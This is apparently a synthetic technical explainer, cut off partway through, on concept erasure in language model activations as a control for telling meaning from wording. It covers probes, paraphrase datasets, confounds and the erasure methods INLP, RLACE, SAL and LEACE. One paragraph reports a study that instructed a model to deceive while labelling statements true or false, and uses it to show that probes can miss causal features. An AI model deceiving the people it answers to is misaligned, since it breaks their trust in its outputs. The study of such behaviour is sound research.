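# Concept erasure in language model activations as a control for separating meaning from wording

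## What concept erasure is and why it can serve as a control

Concept erasure edits the internal state of a neural network so that a classifier can no longer recover one chosen property of the input from it. In a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, the gender of the person a text describes, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The research group EleutherAI gives two purposes for erasure in its summary of *LEACE*, a method for linear erasure. One is fairness, as when a developer wants a model to ignore gender or race. The other is interpretability, where a researcher removes a concept to see how the model's behaviour changes.

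In interpretability research, erasure is a control in the ordinary laboratory sense. Suppose a model correctly names a country's capital however the user words the question. It may rely on what the questions mean, or on a few words that all the versions share. Researchers could tell which if they could remove the meaning while keeping the words, and then do the reverse. So far they have run only parts of that experiment.

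### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, the token's activation. Nearly all current models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how the parts of a transformer layer work together. An attention module mostly moves information between tokens. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately, and it often does the work of recalling facts. Both modules add their output to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation after layer *n* is

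h(n) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(n) + m(n)]

where h(0) is the token's initial embedding and a(k) and m(k) are what the attention module and the MLP of layer k contribute. Later layers work from this sum, so an edit to the activation at layer 10 changes the input to everything after it. The weights, meaning the numbers the model learned in training, stay as they were.

### Meaning and wording

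Semantic content is what a text means. Surface content is its wording, word order and form. Three sentences show how far apart the two can lie:

- The company sued its former lawyer.
- The firm took legal action against an attorney it used to employ.
- The lawyer sued his former company.

The sentence about the attorney paraphrases the one about the company, but the only word they share is "the". The sentence in which the lawyer sues repeats five of the original's six words but describes a different lawsuit. A system that matched sentences by lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, would pair the original with the wrong sentence.

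Ordinary text rarely separates meaning from wording cleanly, because people who say the same thing tend to use some of the same words. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found it unsurprising that their method could isolate meaning in a standard paraphrase collection, since many of the paraphrases shared words with the sentences they matched. Activations that seem to track meaning may therefore be tracking vocabulary.

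### What a probe can establish

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier, to find out what activations contain. They train it to predict some linguistic property from the model's representations, as Belinkov (2021) describes in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*. A linear probe multiplies the activation h by a learned matrix W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction. For the concept "paraphrase", a researcher would run many sentence pairs through the model, train the probe on the activations, and score it on pairs not used in training. A high score means that a linear rule can predict the label from the activations.

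A probe's success in reading a concept from an activation does not mean that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with the concept, as lexical overlap does with paraphrase. And a sufficiently flexible probe can learn the task by itself. The standard check for that last problem is a control task, in which the same kind of probe is trained on random labels to see how much better it does on the real ones. This detects an overly flexible probe, but it doesn't show what the model does with the activation.

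Information can be present in a model's activations even when the model makes little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a linear rule could recover a concept's parent category from activations, and whether the directions involved also controlled the model's word predictions. Accuracy ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9 across four models. The score for control over predictions mostly fell between 0.35 and 0.7, but in Qwen3 14B it was often low even where accuracy was reasonable.

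In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive while labeling factual statements true or false. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features and ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with a probe for truth and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features disturbed the probe's own output more than removing the shared ones did. The study covers only one model and one task, but it clearly shows that the probe relied on features that matter little to the model's answers.

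In concept erasure, the researcher deletes the information a probe found and then measures the model's performance, rather than the probe's. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) made this a standard test.

### The procedure

Studies differ in detail, but an erasure experiment generally has five steps.

1. **Label examples.** Every example needs a value for the concept, such as "paraphrase" or "not paraphrase". Some concepts resist this. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods that explain model decisions, applied erasure only to a disease-detection dataset, where a symptom can simply be absent, and not to datasets in which the concept switches between two present values, such as one occupation and another. "Not a paraphrase" looks like a plain absence, though it covers both the near-copy about the lawyer and a sentence about the weather.

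2. **Collect activations.** The researcher runs the unedited model on the examples and stores the vectors at a chosen layer and token position.

3. **Fit an eraser.** The eraser is the function that performs the edit. The simplest kind takes the direction w along which a linear probe separates the two labels and subtracts the part of each activation that lies along it: h′ = h − [(h·w)/(w·w)] w. If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 4 and w·w = 2, so the eraser subtracts 2w and leaves h′ = (1, −1). The product of h′ and w is zero, as it will be for every other activation after the edit, so this probe now gives the same output whatever the input.

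4. **Check with fresh probes.** The old probe fails by construction, which proves little. New probes, trained from scratch on edited activations, show whether the concept survives in some other direction. How far they beat chance is the leakage.

5. **Run the edited model on another task, beside a control edit.** The researcher applies the eraser while the model is working, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the score with that of the unedited model. Since any damage might lower a score, a second edit removes the same number of directions at random. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applied this rule to models of brain recordings: it counted a property as used only if erasing it cost more accuracy than the random edit did, among other statistical conditions.

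The result can still mislead whether the score holds or falls. Barez and colleagues warn that if the score holds, the model may have a redundant copy of the information or another route to the answer. Later layers can also rebuild a property that the edit removed from an earlier one. If the score falls, the eraser may have removed something besides the concept. Davies and Khakzar (2024) note in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that the more thoroughly an intervention removes a concept, the more it may damage the rest of the representation. They add that if erasing concept A and erasing concept B lower a score equally, that score cannot show which concept explains the behaviour. No random control can fix this problem, but a second task can help.

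### The logic of dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long inferred how the brain is organised from patterns of damage, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to artificial networks. In a double dissociation, damage to one brain region impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In an erasure experiment, the edits take the place of the lesions. If erasing concept A harms task 1 and spares task 2, while erasing concept B harms task 2 and spares task 1, then the two tasks draw on different information. For meaning and wording, A could be the paraphrase relation and task 1 retrieving facts from reworded prompts, while B could be lexical overlap and task 2 identifying which words two sentences share.

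One half of that pattern alone is much weaker evidence. Damasceno (2010) points out in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* that a patient may fail one task and pass another only because the first is harder. Similarly, if erasing the paraphrase relation ruins a model's factual retrieval but leaves word-spotting intact, word-spotting may be so easy that the model can still do it after any edit of that size.

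The full double dissociation rules this out. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* (Schmidt and Biafora, 2023) gives the argument for experiments on visual awareness, and it also applies here. Suppose that both tasks depend on one quantity r, such as the general health of the activations, and that neither score ever falls when r rises. If the score on task 1 is lower after edit A than after edit B, then A must have left less of r than B did. The score on task 2 then cannot be higher after A than after B, but in a double dissociation it is.

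The two edits must be compared on the same task. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, a chapter on deliberately damaging artificial networks, Bullinaria shows how a weaker pattern can mislead people. If erasing A leaves task 1 at 50% and task 2 at 60%, while erasing B leaves them at 90% and 80%, then task 1 is the worse of the two after A and the better after B. This looks like a crossover, but A has hurt both tasks more than B has. A single resource that the tasks need in different amounts can produce these figures.

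Even a double dissociation supports a claim about information, not about separate mechanisms. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation between reading concrete and abstract words in a network with no separable components. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the concrete words had more semantic features and so made better use of the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into it. The two kinds of word therefore relied on different parts of the network to different degrees. Lesions to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, and lesions to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more.

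Saha and colleagues have come close to running this test on meaning and wording. They learn a linear map that splits an activation into two blocks and a remainder. In small recurrent networks trained on laboratory-style cognitive tasks, they set one block at a time to zero and measured task accuracy. For one pair of tasks in one type of network, their index of double dissociation was 0.00 when the blocks were sets of individual neurons and 0.47 when the map could mix neurons freely. For language models, they trained one block to bring paraphrases together and the other to bring together sentences with the same grammatical template but different words. The blocks did specialise, judging by which sentences were nearest neighbours in each. However, they did not delete a block and measure what the language model could still do, and they name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

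### Unlearning and steering

Some papers use "erasure" to mean unlearning, which changes a model's weights to remove knowledge. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, edits the embeddings as well as the MLPs to remove what a model knows about a topic. It counts the edit as a success if the model fails questions on that topic, still answers questions on neighbouring ones, and does not regain the knowledge after a little retraining. When erasure is used as a control, the facts stay in the weights, the experiment measures their retrieval, and switching the eraser off restores the original model.

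Steering also edits activations, but it adds a vector to them instead of removing information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses the formula h′ = h + αw, where w is a direction and α sets the strength of the edit. Steering tests whether moving along w changes the output, while erasure tests whether the model relies on the information w carries. Because steering shifts every activation by the same amount, the differences between examples remain, and a probe with an adjusted threshold would separate paraphrases from non-paraphrases as well as before.

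### From word embeddings to language models

Concept erasure began with embeddings of single words. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a direction that separated words like "he" from words like "she", and removed it from other words, such as the names of occupations, to reduce bias. Two years later, as Barez and colleagues recount, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues showed that a trained probe could be used to change a model's behaviour as well as inspect it. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues automated the removal by fitting one probe after another and projecting out what each one found, and amnesic probing used their algorithm to test what information a language model uses. Researchers now apply the method well beyond grammar and gender. For example, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses it to test whether a model's reports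 about its own appetite for risk and its actual choices have separate causes.

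## Building labelled examples of paraphrase from standard datasets

An eraser removes whatever separates examples with one label from examples with another, so an experiment on meaning and wording depends on how people have labelled paraphrases. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure. By that definition, "Avoid procrastination" is a paraphrase of "Stop postponing what you seek to do", although they share no words. Other cases depend on context, such as "We met at the club", which is a paraphrase of "We met at the nightclub" only if the club is a nightclub. Wahle argues that a yes-or-no label doesn't show which linguistic changes preserve the meaning, and proposes labelling the types of change instead. Most standard datasets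 still use yes-or-no labels, and they differ in what they count as a paraphrase.

### News sentences, duplicate questions and scrambled words

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus consists of 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, started from about 13 million pairs found in clusters of related articles. They filtered these by length and shared words, then used a classifier to pick out likely paraphrases. Two people judged whether the sentences in each pair were "semantically equivalent", and a third settled disagreements. The two judges agreed 84% of the time, and 67% of the pairs were judged equivalent.

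The standard was loose enough to pass a pair in which both sentences report that Charles O. Prince will succeed a Mr. Weill, but only one mentions that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. Dolan and Brockett explain that requiring each sentence to imply the other would have left only nearly identical sentences. When they tried to make the criteria more concrete, the judges agreed less. Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) object in *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* that under this standard two sentences can count as equivalent when they give different information about the same topic. The way the pairs were found is an even bigger problem for erasure, because every pair had to share at least three words. The corpus therefore has no paraphrases like Wahle's, and its mean lexical overlap is 0.7.

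Quora Question Pairs is much larger. Quora wants a single page for each distinct question, so it would merge "What is the most populous state in the USA?" with "Which state in the United States has the most people?". Quora's first sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of them from pairs of "related questions". Sharma, Graesser and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Understanding with the Quora Question Pairs Dataset*, counted 404,290 labelled pairs, of which 36.9% were duplicates. Some labels looked wrong to them. For example, "What bird is this?" and "What is this bird?" are labelled as different questions, while "What programming languages do what?" and "What do all programming languages do?" are labelled as duplicates. *Quora Question Pair Analysis*, a public notebook on the data, calls the labels "inherently subjective".

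Dumpala and colleagues object to question pairs for a different reason. Two questions count as equivalent if they have the same answer, and judging that can take knowledge of the world as well as of language. This matters if the experiment later tests factual retrieval. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is home to the Louvre?" have different meanings but the same answer, Paris. If a labeller marked such pairs as duplicates, the label would partly track the answer, and erasing it could damage retrieval directly.

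Neither collection has many non-paraphrases that share most of their words. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 Quora pairs in which both questions used exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. They built PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, to supply the missing non-paraphrases. A program swapped words of the same type within a Quora or Wikipedia sentence and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. One such pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Swapping usually changes the meaning, so they also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly produced paraphrases with similar wording. Five people rated each generated pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four of them agreed. Combining these ratings gave labels for further pairs,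 bringing the total to 108,463.

PAWS showed how much models relied on shared words. BERT, an early transformer model, scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs after training on Quora's labels. On the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions it scored 33.5%, well below chance, because it treated high word overlap as a sign of paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised this score to 85.0%. An eraser fitted to Quora's labels could rely on word overlap in the same way.

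*ParaFusion* (2024), which introduces a rival dataset, describes a considerable part of PAWS as noisy but the labelled part as high quality. The noisy part is probably an additional set of 656,000 Wikipedia pairs, in which Zhang and colleagues simply labelled every swap a non-paraphrase and every back translation a paraphrase. The human-checked data also needs some cleaning, because annotators repairing a garbled swap sometimes restored the original sentence. As a result, about 8% of the corpus pairs a sentence with itself, and a researcher should remove these pairs before fitting an eraser.

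### Captions and factual prompts

SugarCrepe++ contains 4,757 triplets of image captions, each made up of an anchor, a paraphrase and a distractor. The anchors and distractors come from an earlier dataset, SugarCrepe. Dumpala and colleagues had the language model Mistral 7B write the paraphrases, and had a second copy of the model check that the meaning was the same. Two human experts then corrected the remaining errors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, reproduce this triplet:

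- Anchor: "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake."
- Paraphrase: "The child looks at a cupcake while holding a spoon."
- Distractor: "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake."

In 911 of the triplets, the distractor swaps two objects or attributes but keeps the anchor's exact words. In the other 3,846, it replaces an object, an attribute or a relation. Two captions count as paraphrases only if each implies the other.

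CounterFact is the dataset closest to factual retrieval, because every prompt calls for a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it to test methods that change what a model has stored. Each of its 21,919 records concerns a subject, a relation and an object. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), the subject is Selma Kurz, the object is Vienna, the prompt is "Selma Kurz was employed in", and a paraphrase is "Selma Kurz took up work in". People wrote several templates for each relation, and a program fills in the subject's name, but nobody judges the pairs individually. The dataset has 42,876 paraphrase prompts and 82,650 "neighbourhood" prompts, which use the same relation with a different subject and can serve as distractors.

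In this construction, a paraphrase keeps the subject and changes the template, while a close distractor keeps the template and changes the subject, so checking whether the names match is enough to tell them apart. An eraser fitted to such pairs might remove the identity of the subject. Retrieval would then collapse because the activations no longer identified the subject, whatever role paraphrase played. Adding non-paraphrases with the same subject, such as "Selma Kurz was born in", would fix this. The name seems to be an easy cue. Rizwan and colleagues found that models trained to compare meanings were nearly perfect on CounterFact but struggled on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changed.

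CounterFact contains paraphrases, but it also has "generation prompts", such as "The best restaurants around Autonomous University of Madrid include", which only hint at the fact in question. Two statements can also mean the same thing but need different completions when used as prompts. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" is completed by "Seattle", while "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" is completed by "the Space Needle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that a model stores these two forms of the fact separately, so changing both takes two edits. In a retrieval experiment, two prompts should therefore count as paraphrases only if the same object completes both.

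### From a label on two texts to a label on one vector

All these labels describe a relation between two texts, but an eraser edits one vector at a time and needs a label for each. A single text such as "Selma Kurz was employed in" can't be labelled a paraphrase or a non-paraphrase by itself.

The simplest solution is to put both sentences in one prompt and read the activation of the last token. In GPT-style models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's activation can hold information about both sentences. The researcher can then give that activation the pair's label and write the edited vector back at the same layer and position. It's best not to ask in the prompt whether the sentences match, because the last token may then also hold the model's forthcoming "yes" or "no", and the eraser may remove that answer instead of the relation between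 the sentences.

The prompts in the retrieval test should have the same form as those used to fit the eraser. An ordinary factual prompt has only one sentence, so it contains no pair that could be labelled a paraphrase, and the direction that the eraser removes may have a different meaning there or none at all. If the retrieval score on such prompts did not drop after erasure, that would show very little. Each test prompt could instead begin with a reworded version of the question, without its answer, followed by the question itself.

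A researcher can also run the two sentences through the model separately and combine the resulting activations, u and v. Sharma and colleagues tried this on Quora pairs, using sums of word vectors instead of model activations. When they concatenated u and v, a linear classifier scored 63.0%, no better than always answering "not a duplicate", while a classifier with a curved boundary scored 76.9%. A linear classifier can only add a score for u to a score for v, so it can't detect whether the two match, and a linear eraser can miss the relation for the same reason. Inserting the edited activation back into the model is also awkward, because the new value of u would depend on v, which is missing when the model runs on a single prompt.

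The difference u − v at first looks better. If P is the matrix of a projection, then

Pu − Pv = P(u − v)

so applying P to each sentence during its own run has the same effect as applying it to the difference. The edit can therefore go back into the model. Paraphrase has no order, however. If u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), the difference is (2, 0) one way round and (−2, 0) the other. Once every pair appears in both orders, the differences average zero for paraphrases and non-paraphrases alike, and a linear eraser has nothing to remove. The absolute difference is (2, 0) both ways and so avoids the problem, but an edited absolute difference doesn't determine what u and v should become. It is useful for probing, but there is no general way to put it back.

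The remaining option is to label single prompts instead of pairs, giving all wordings of one meaning the same label, such as "where Selma Kurz worked". The edit then works on any single prompt in a running model, but it erases information about which meaning a prompt has, rather than whether two prompts match. Without that information the model can't select the right fact, so its score will almost certainly fall. The fall would be informative only when compared with the effect of erasing wording.

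The number of distinct meaning labels is also limited, because a linear eraser for k labels may have to remove as many as k − 1 directions. GPT-2 XL activations have 1,600 dimensions, so giving each CounterFact record its own label could cause the eraser to remove the whole activation. Labelling prompts by relation is feasible, since CounterFact has only about 34 relations.

Wording needs labels as well, and studies of sentence form get them by matching sentences with the same part-of-speech pattern. CounterFact's templates can't be used directly as wording labels because each template belongs to one relation, so labelling by template also labels the meaning. A wording label has to apply across relations, for example by marking whether the subject comes first.

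### When overlap predicts the label

Suppose a researcher uses joint prompts and has collected 1,000 pairs:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 400 | 100 |
| Not a paraphrase | 100 | 400 |

Someone who ignored meaning and answered "paraphrase" only when overlap was high would be correct on 400 paraphrases and 400 non-paraphrases, or 80% of the pairs. The same correlation can affect an eraser. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, where the first is 1 when overlap is high and 0 when it is low, and the second is 1 for paraphrases and 0 for non-paraphrases. The first number averages 0.8 among paraphrases and 0.2 among non-paraphrases, so the direction between the two class averages is (0.6, 1). An eraser that removes this direction removes a mixture of overlap and meaning.

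Checking for leakage adds to the problem, because a fresh probe could still reach 80% accuracy by using word overlap after an eraser had removed only the meaning. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the concept had survived. To bring the probe down to 50% on this sample, any eraser would have to remove overlap too. If retrieval then failed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the loss of meaning or the loss of overlap had caused it.

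With 250 pairs in each cell, overlap doesn't predict the class. The overlap number averages 0.5 in both classes, so the direction between them becomes (0, 1) and the eraser leaves overlap unchanged. To balance the original sample, the researcher could keep 100 pairs from each cell and discard the other 600, but weighting the pairs wastes less data. If each pair in the large cells counts as 0.625 of a pair and each pair in the small cells as 2.5, every cell has a total weight of 250. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones.

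Even with balanced counts, word overlap can still predict the label. Among the high-overlap pairs, the paraphrases might share 90% of their words and the non-paraphrases 70%. It is safer to match the full distribution of overlap between paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Other surface features can also predict the label. Sharma and colleagues trained decision trees on 25 simple features of Quora pairs, including length, shared words, the presence of "not" and whether the last words matched. The trees averaged 74.6% accuracy, against 63.1% for always answering "not a duplicate". Before fitting an eraser, a researcher can train a similar classifier on surface features alone, using the balanced set, and check that it does no better than chance.

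Wrong labels do less harm if they are random than if they follow word overlap. If a random share e of the labels in each class is wrong, the gap between the class averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e but still points the same way. An error rate of 10% would leave 80% of the gap, and more data can make up for that. But if labellers tend to call two sentences paraphrases because they share words, the label becomes even more closely tied to overlap.

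Adversarial datasets don't always remove the confound. In many SugarCrepe++ triplets, the distractor shares more words with the anchor than the paraphrase does, so high overlap predicts "not a paraphrase". An eraser can rely on that link as easily as on the usual one between high overlap and paraphrase. PAWS does better by keeping overlap high in both classes. On its Wikipedia pairs, a simple model that ignored long-range word order scored 55.8%, the same as it would have scored by labelling every pair a non-paraphrase. However, PAWS only covers high-overlap pairs, so an eraser fitted on it might miss paraphrases that use very different words.

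Those are the hardest pairs to find. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) aimed to collect paraphrases with as little lexical overlap as possible, and could help fill that cell. But each source has to supply both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, because filling each cell from a different dataset would create a new shortcut. For example, if the low-overlap paraphrases were captions and the low-overlap non-paraphrases were Quora questions, a question mark would reveal the label.

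### Splits and shuffled labels

Balancing the cells doesn't stop a probe from memorising particular sentences. About a fifth of the 537,933 distinct questions in the Quora data occur in more than one pair, and one question occurs in 158. If the same question appears in both training and test pairs, a probe can learn that pairs containing it are usually duplicates. Sharma and colleagues compared a random split with one in which no question appeared in both the training and test sets. A linear classifier that used sequences of up to three words scored 78.8% on the random split and 65.9% on the second. Always answering "not a duplicate" scores about 63%, so the classifier's lead over that baseline fell from about 16 percentage points to about 3.

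To keep a sentence from appearing in more than one split, a researcher can treat each pair as a link between two texts and put all texts connected by a chain of links into the same split. Texts on the same topic should also stay together, such as news sentences about one event or captions of one image. In CounterFact the main risk is shared templates, because each relation has an average of 645 records that all draw on the same few templates. A random split of the records would put nearly every template in the data used to fit the eraser. Holding out whole relations tests whether the eraser has captured anything more general than those templates.

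Shuffled labels, which researchers already use to check probes, can also provide a baseline for an eraser. The researcher reassigns the labels at random, fits an eraser of the same size, and measures retrieval. Here it's more useful to shuffle the labels separately within the high-overlap pairs and within the low-overlap pairs, because a full shuffle would break the link between label and overlap. In the 400/100 sample, overlap would still predict the new labels with 80% accuracy, but meaning would not improve the prediction. An eraser fitted to these labels should remove overlap and little else. If it hurts retrieval as much as the eraser fitted to the true labels, the damage from the true-label eraser is not evidence that retrieval depends on the paraphrase relation.

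### Choosing a token and a layer

Facts and paraphrase relations may not be readable at the same token. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used causal tracing to look for stored facts. This method adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which makes the correct answer much less likely, and then restores one activation at a time to see which ones raise the answer's probability again. With the noise, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 8.5%. Restoring the activation of the subject's last token at around layer 15 of 48 raised this to 15.0%. Edits to stored facts also worked best at that token, in the middle layers.

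That suggests placing the eraser at the subject's last token, but the activation there often can't contain the information to be erased. "Selma Kurz was employed in" and "Selma Kurz took up work in" both begin with the name. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so the activation of "Kurz" is identical in the two prompts, and also in "Selma Kurz was born in". No probe could use it to predict how the sentence will continue. A researcher who wants to erase at the subject needs templates that put the wording before the subject. Otherwise the last token of the prompt is the better choice.

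Another option is to average the activations of all tokens. Rizwan and colleagues found that averages generally separated paraphrases from distractors better than the last token did, particularly on CounterFact. A projection fitted to the average can be applied inside the model, because projecting every token's activation also projects their average. But this edits the whole prompt, including the subject, so it risks more side effects.

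Layers are harder to choose, because the best layer for reading meaning may come too late to affect retrieval. In the same study, paraphrases and distractors separated most reliably in the later layers. Between about 40% and 60% of the way through the models, linear probes had trouble identifying words, and scores on many tests of meaning were also weak. An eraser fitted in that range might show low leakage only because there was little for a probe to find, so the probe's score before erasure needs reporting too. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, had earlier found the least confusion between paraphrases and distractors in the early layers, just after the first, and chose layer 2 for their own method. The two studies used different models, and neither settles where to erase. In GPT-2 XL, causal tracing found that attention at the last token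 contributed most to the answer around layer 32, so an edit at layer 40 might come after the model had retrieved the fact.

It therefore makes sense to fit erasers at several layers and report the results for all of them. If the main result must rest on one layer, the researcher should choose it from probe scores on a separate set of pairs before measuring retrieval, because one of 48 layers may well give the expected result by chance.

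## Linear erasure and what its theorems guarantee

Most concept erasers are linear, or more exactly affine, meaning they multiply an activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant. This edit is simple enough for researchers to prove what it removes. They prove a property called linear guardedness, which holds when no linear predictor can use the activations to beat the best constant guess about the concept. If 60% of sentence pairs are paraphrases, the best constant guess gives every pair a 60% probability of being one, and no linear probe on guarded activations can do better.

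Researchers have measured beating the guess in two ways. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used accuracy, so a concept was guarded if no linear classifier was more accurate than always naming the most common label. *LEACE* uses expected loss, the penalty a probe minimises in training, and requires that no linear predictor beat the guess under any convex loss. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual training losses, are both convex.

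### Why the class means decide the matter

With this definition, a concept is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The proof in *LEACE* covers any number of classes, but the two-class case is enough to show how it works.

Suppose the paraphrases and the non-paraphrases have the same mean activation m. A linear predictor outputs b + Wh for an activation h, so its average output is b + Wm in both classes. If the loss is convex, then by Jensen's inequality the average loss in each class is at least the loss at that average output. Replacing every prediction with the constant b + Wm therefore does not increase the average loss, so no linear predictor can have a lower average loss than the best constant prediction.

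Now suppose the means differ. Let p be the share of paraphrases, and μ₁ and μ₀ the mean activations of paraphrases and non-paraphrases. A probe whose weights are all zero gives every pair the probability p, which is the best constant guess. The gradient of its cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁)

This isn't zero, so moving the weights a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ gives a linear probe with lower loss than the constant predictor.

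The covariance between the activation and a label z of 1 or 0 is p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where p is the probability that z = 1 and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations for the two labels. Equal means, zero covariance and linear guardedness are therefore equivalent. An eraser that multiplies activations by a matrix P also multiplies this covariance by P, so it succeeds if and only if Pd = 0, where d = μ₁ − μ₀. For a yes-or-no concept such as paraphrase, the eraser needs to remove only one direction, even from an activation with 1,600 dimensions.

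However, the theorem is about loss, and a linear rule can sometimes still beat a constant guess on accuracy. For example, suppose an activation is a single number. It is −1 for three quarters of the paraphrases and 3 for the rest, and 1 for three quarters of the non-paraphrases and −3 for the rest. Both classes average zero, so the concept is guarded, but labeling every negative number a paraphrase would be right 75% of the time. A logistic probe would not learn this rule, because the outliers would add too much to its loss, and would output 50% for every pair.

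### Mean projection, INLP, RLACE and SAL

A two-number activation can show how the erasers differ. Let x1 = s + u and x2 = u, where s is the concept, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and u is independent information with mean 0 and variance 1. An ideal eraser would remove s and keep u. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is d = (2, 0). A linear probe can recover s perfectly by computing x1 − x2.

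Mean projection follows directly from the theorem. It subtracts the part of each activation that lies along d, which here sets x1 to zero and leaves (0, u). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed it to replace a method that used many projections when one was enough. They recognised that a few outliers can pull a class mean away from most of its members, as in the example with 75% accuracy. Their alternative uses the Tukey median, a multidimensional median that outliers move much less. However, it takes so much computation in high dimensions that they recommend the mean.

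The method they wanted to replace was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until new classifiers are about as accurate as always guessing the most common label. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on the embeddings of words with a male or female association, and a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%.

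In the small example, INLP's first round fails to remove the concept. The classifier computes x1 − x2, so INLP removes the direction (1, −1), and both numbers become s/2 + u, which still depends on s. If u follows a normal distribution, a new classifier can identify s about 69% of the time. INLP then removes the remaining direction, (1, 1), and the activation becomes (0, 0), which erases u along with the concept.

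INLP is also wasteful on real embeddings. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the gender experiments, INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to match what mean projection achieved in one, and it disturbed the words' nearest neighbours more. INLP did score better on some tests of bias and on one test of word similarity, where its correlation with human ratings was 0.489, against 0.373 for mean projection. These advantages disappeared when they followed mean projection with a few random projections, so the extra rounds had helped for reasons unrelated to gender. A researcher who uses INLP as a control could therefore mistake the effect of deleting many directions for the effect of deleting the concept.

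Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, explained why INLP removes too much. They treat erasure as a minimax problem in which a predictor adjusts its weights to lower its loss, while a projection limited to removing k directions is adjusted to raise it. For linear regression, the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between activation and label. INLP instead starts by removing the direction of the best regressor's weights, which is generally different, as (1, −1) is in the example. For logistic regression, they did not find a formula for the solution. Because the set of allowed projections isn't convex, they enlarge it to the smallest convex set that contains it, then alternate small steps for the predictor and the projection. They call this method R-LACE, usually written RLACE.

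Spectral attribute removal (SAL) erases a concept without training a predictor. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) decompose the matrix of covariances between activations and labels into perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly they covary with the labels, and remove the strongest. They found that relatively few labelled examples were enough. For a yes-or-no concept, the only direction is d, so SAL gives the same result as mean projection. With more classes there can be more directions, and *LEACE* proves that SAL guarantees linear guardedness only if it removes all of them.

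### LEACE

Mean projection and SAL are orthogonal projections, which move each activation to the nearest point in the space that remains. That seems to make the edit as small as possible, but the theorem constrains only what P must send to zero. It says nothing about where the rest of the activation must end up. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses this freedom to make the average squared change as small as it can be for any affine eraser that guards the concept. Its formula is

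r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − m)

where m is the mean activation, W is a matrix that whitens the activations, P projects onto the directions in which whitened activations covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Calculating the formula takes three steps.

1. **Whiten.** Stretch and rotate the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. In the example, x1 and x2 have variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and W turns the activation into (2s + u, 2u − s)/√5. The concept s now lies along (2, −1) and u along (1, 2), which are at right angles.

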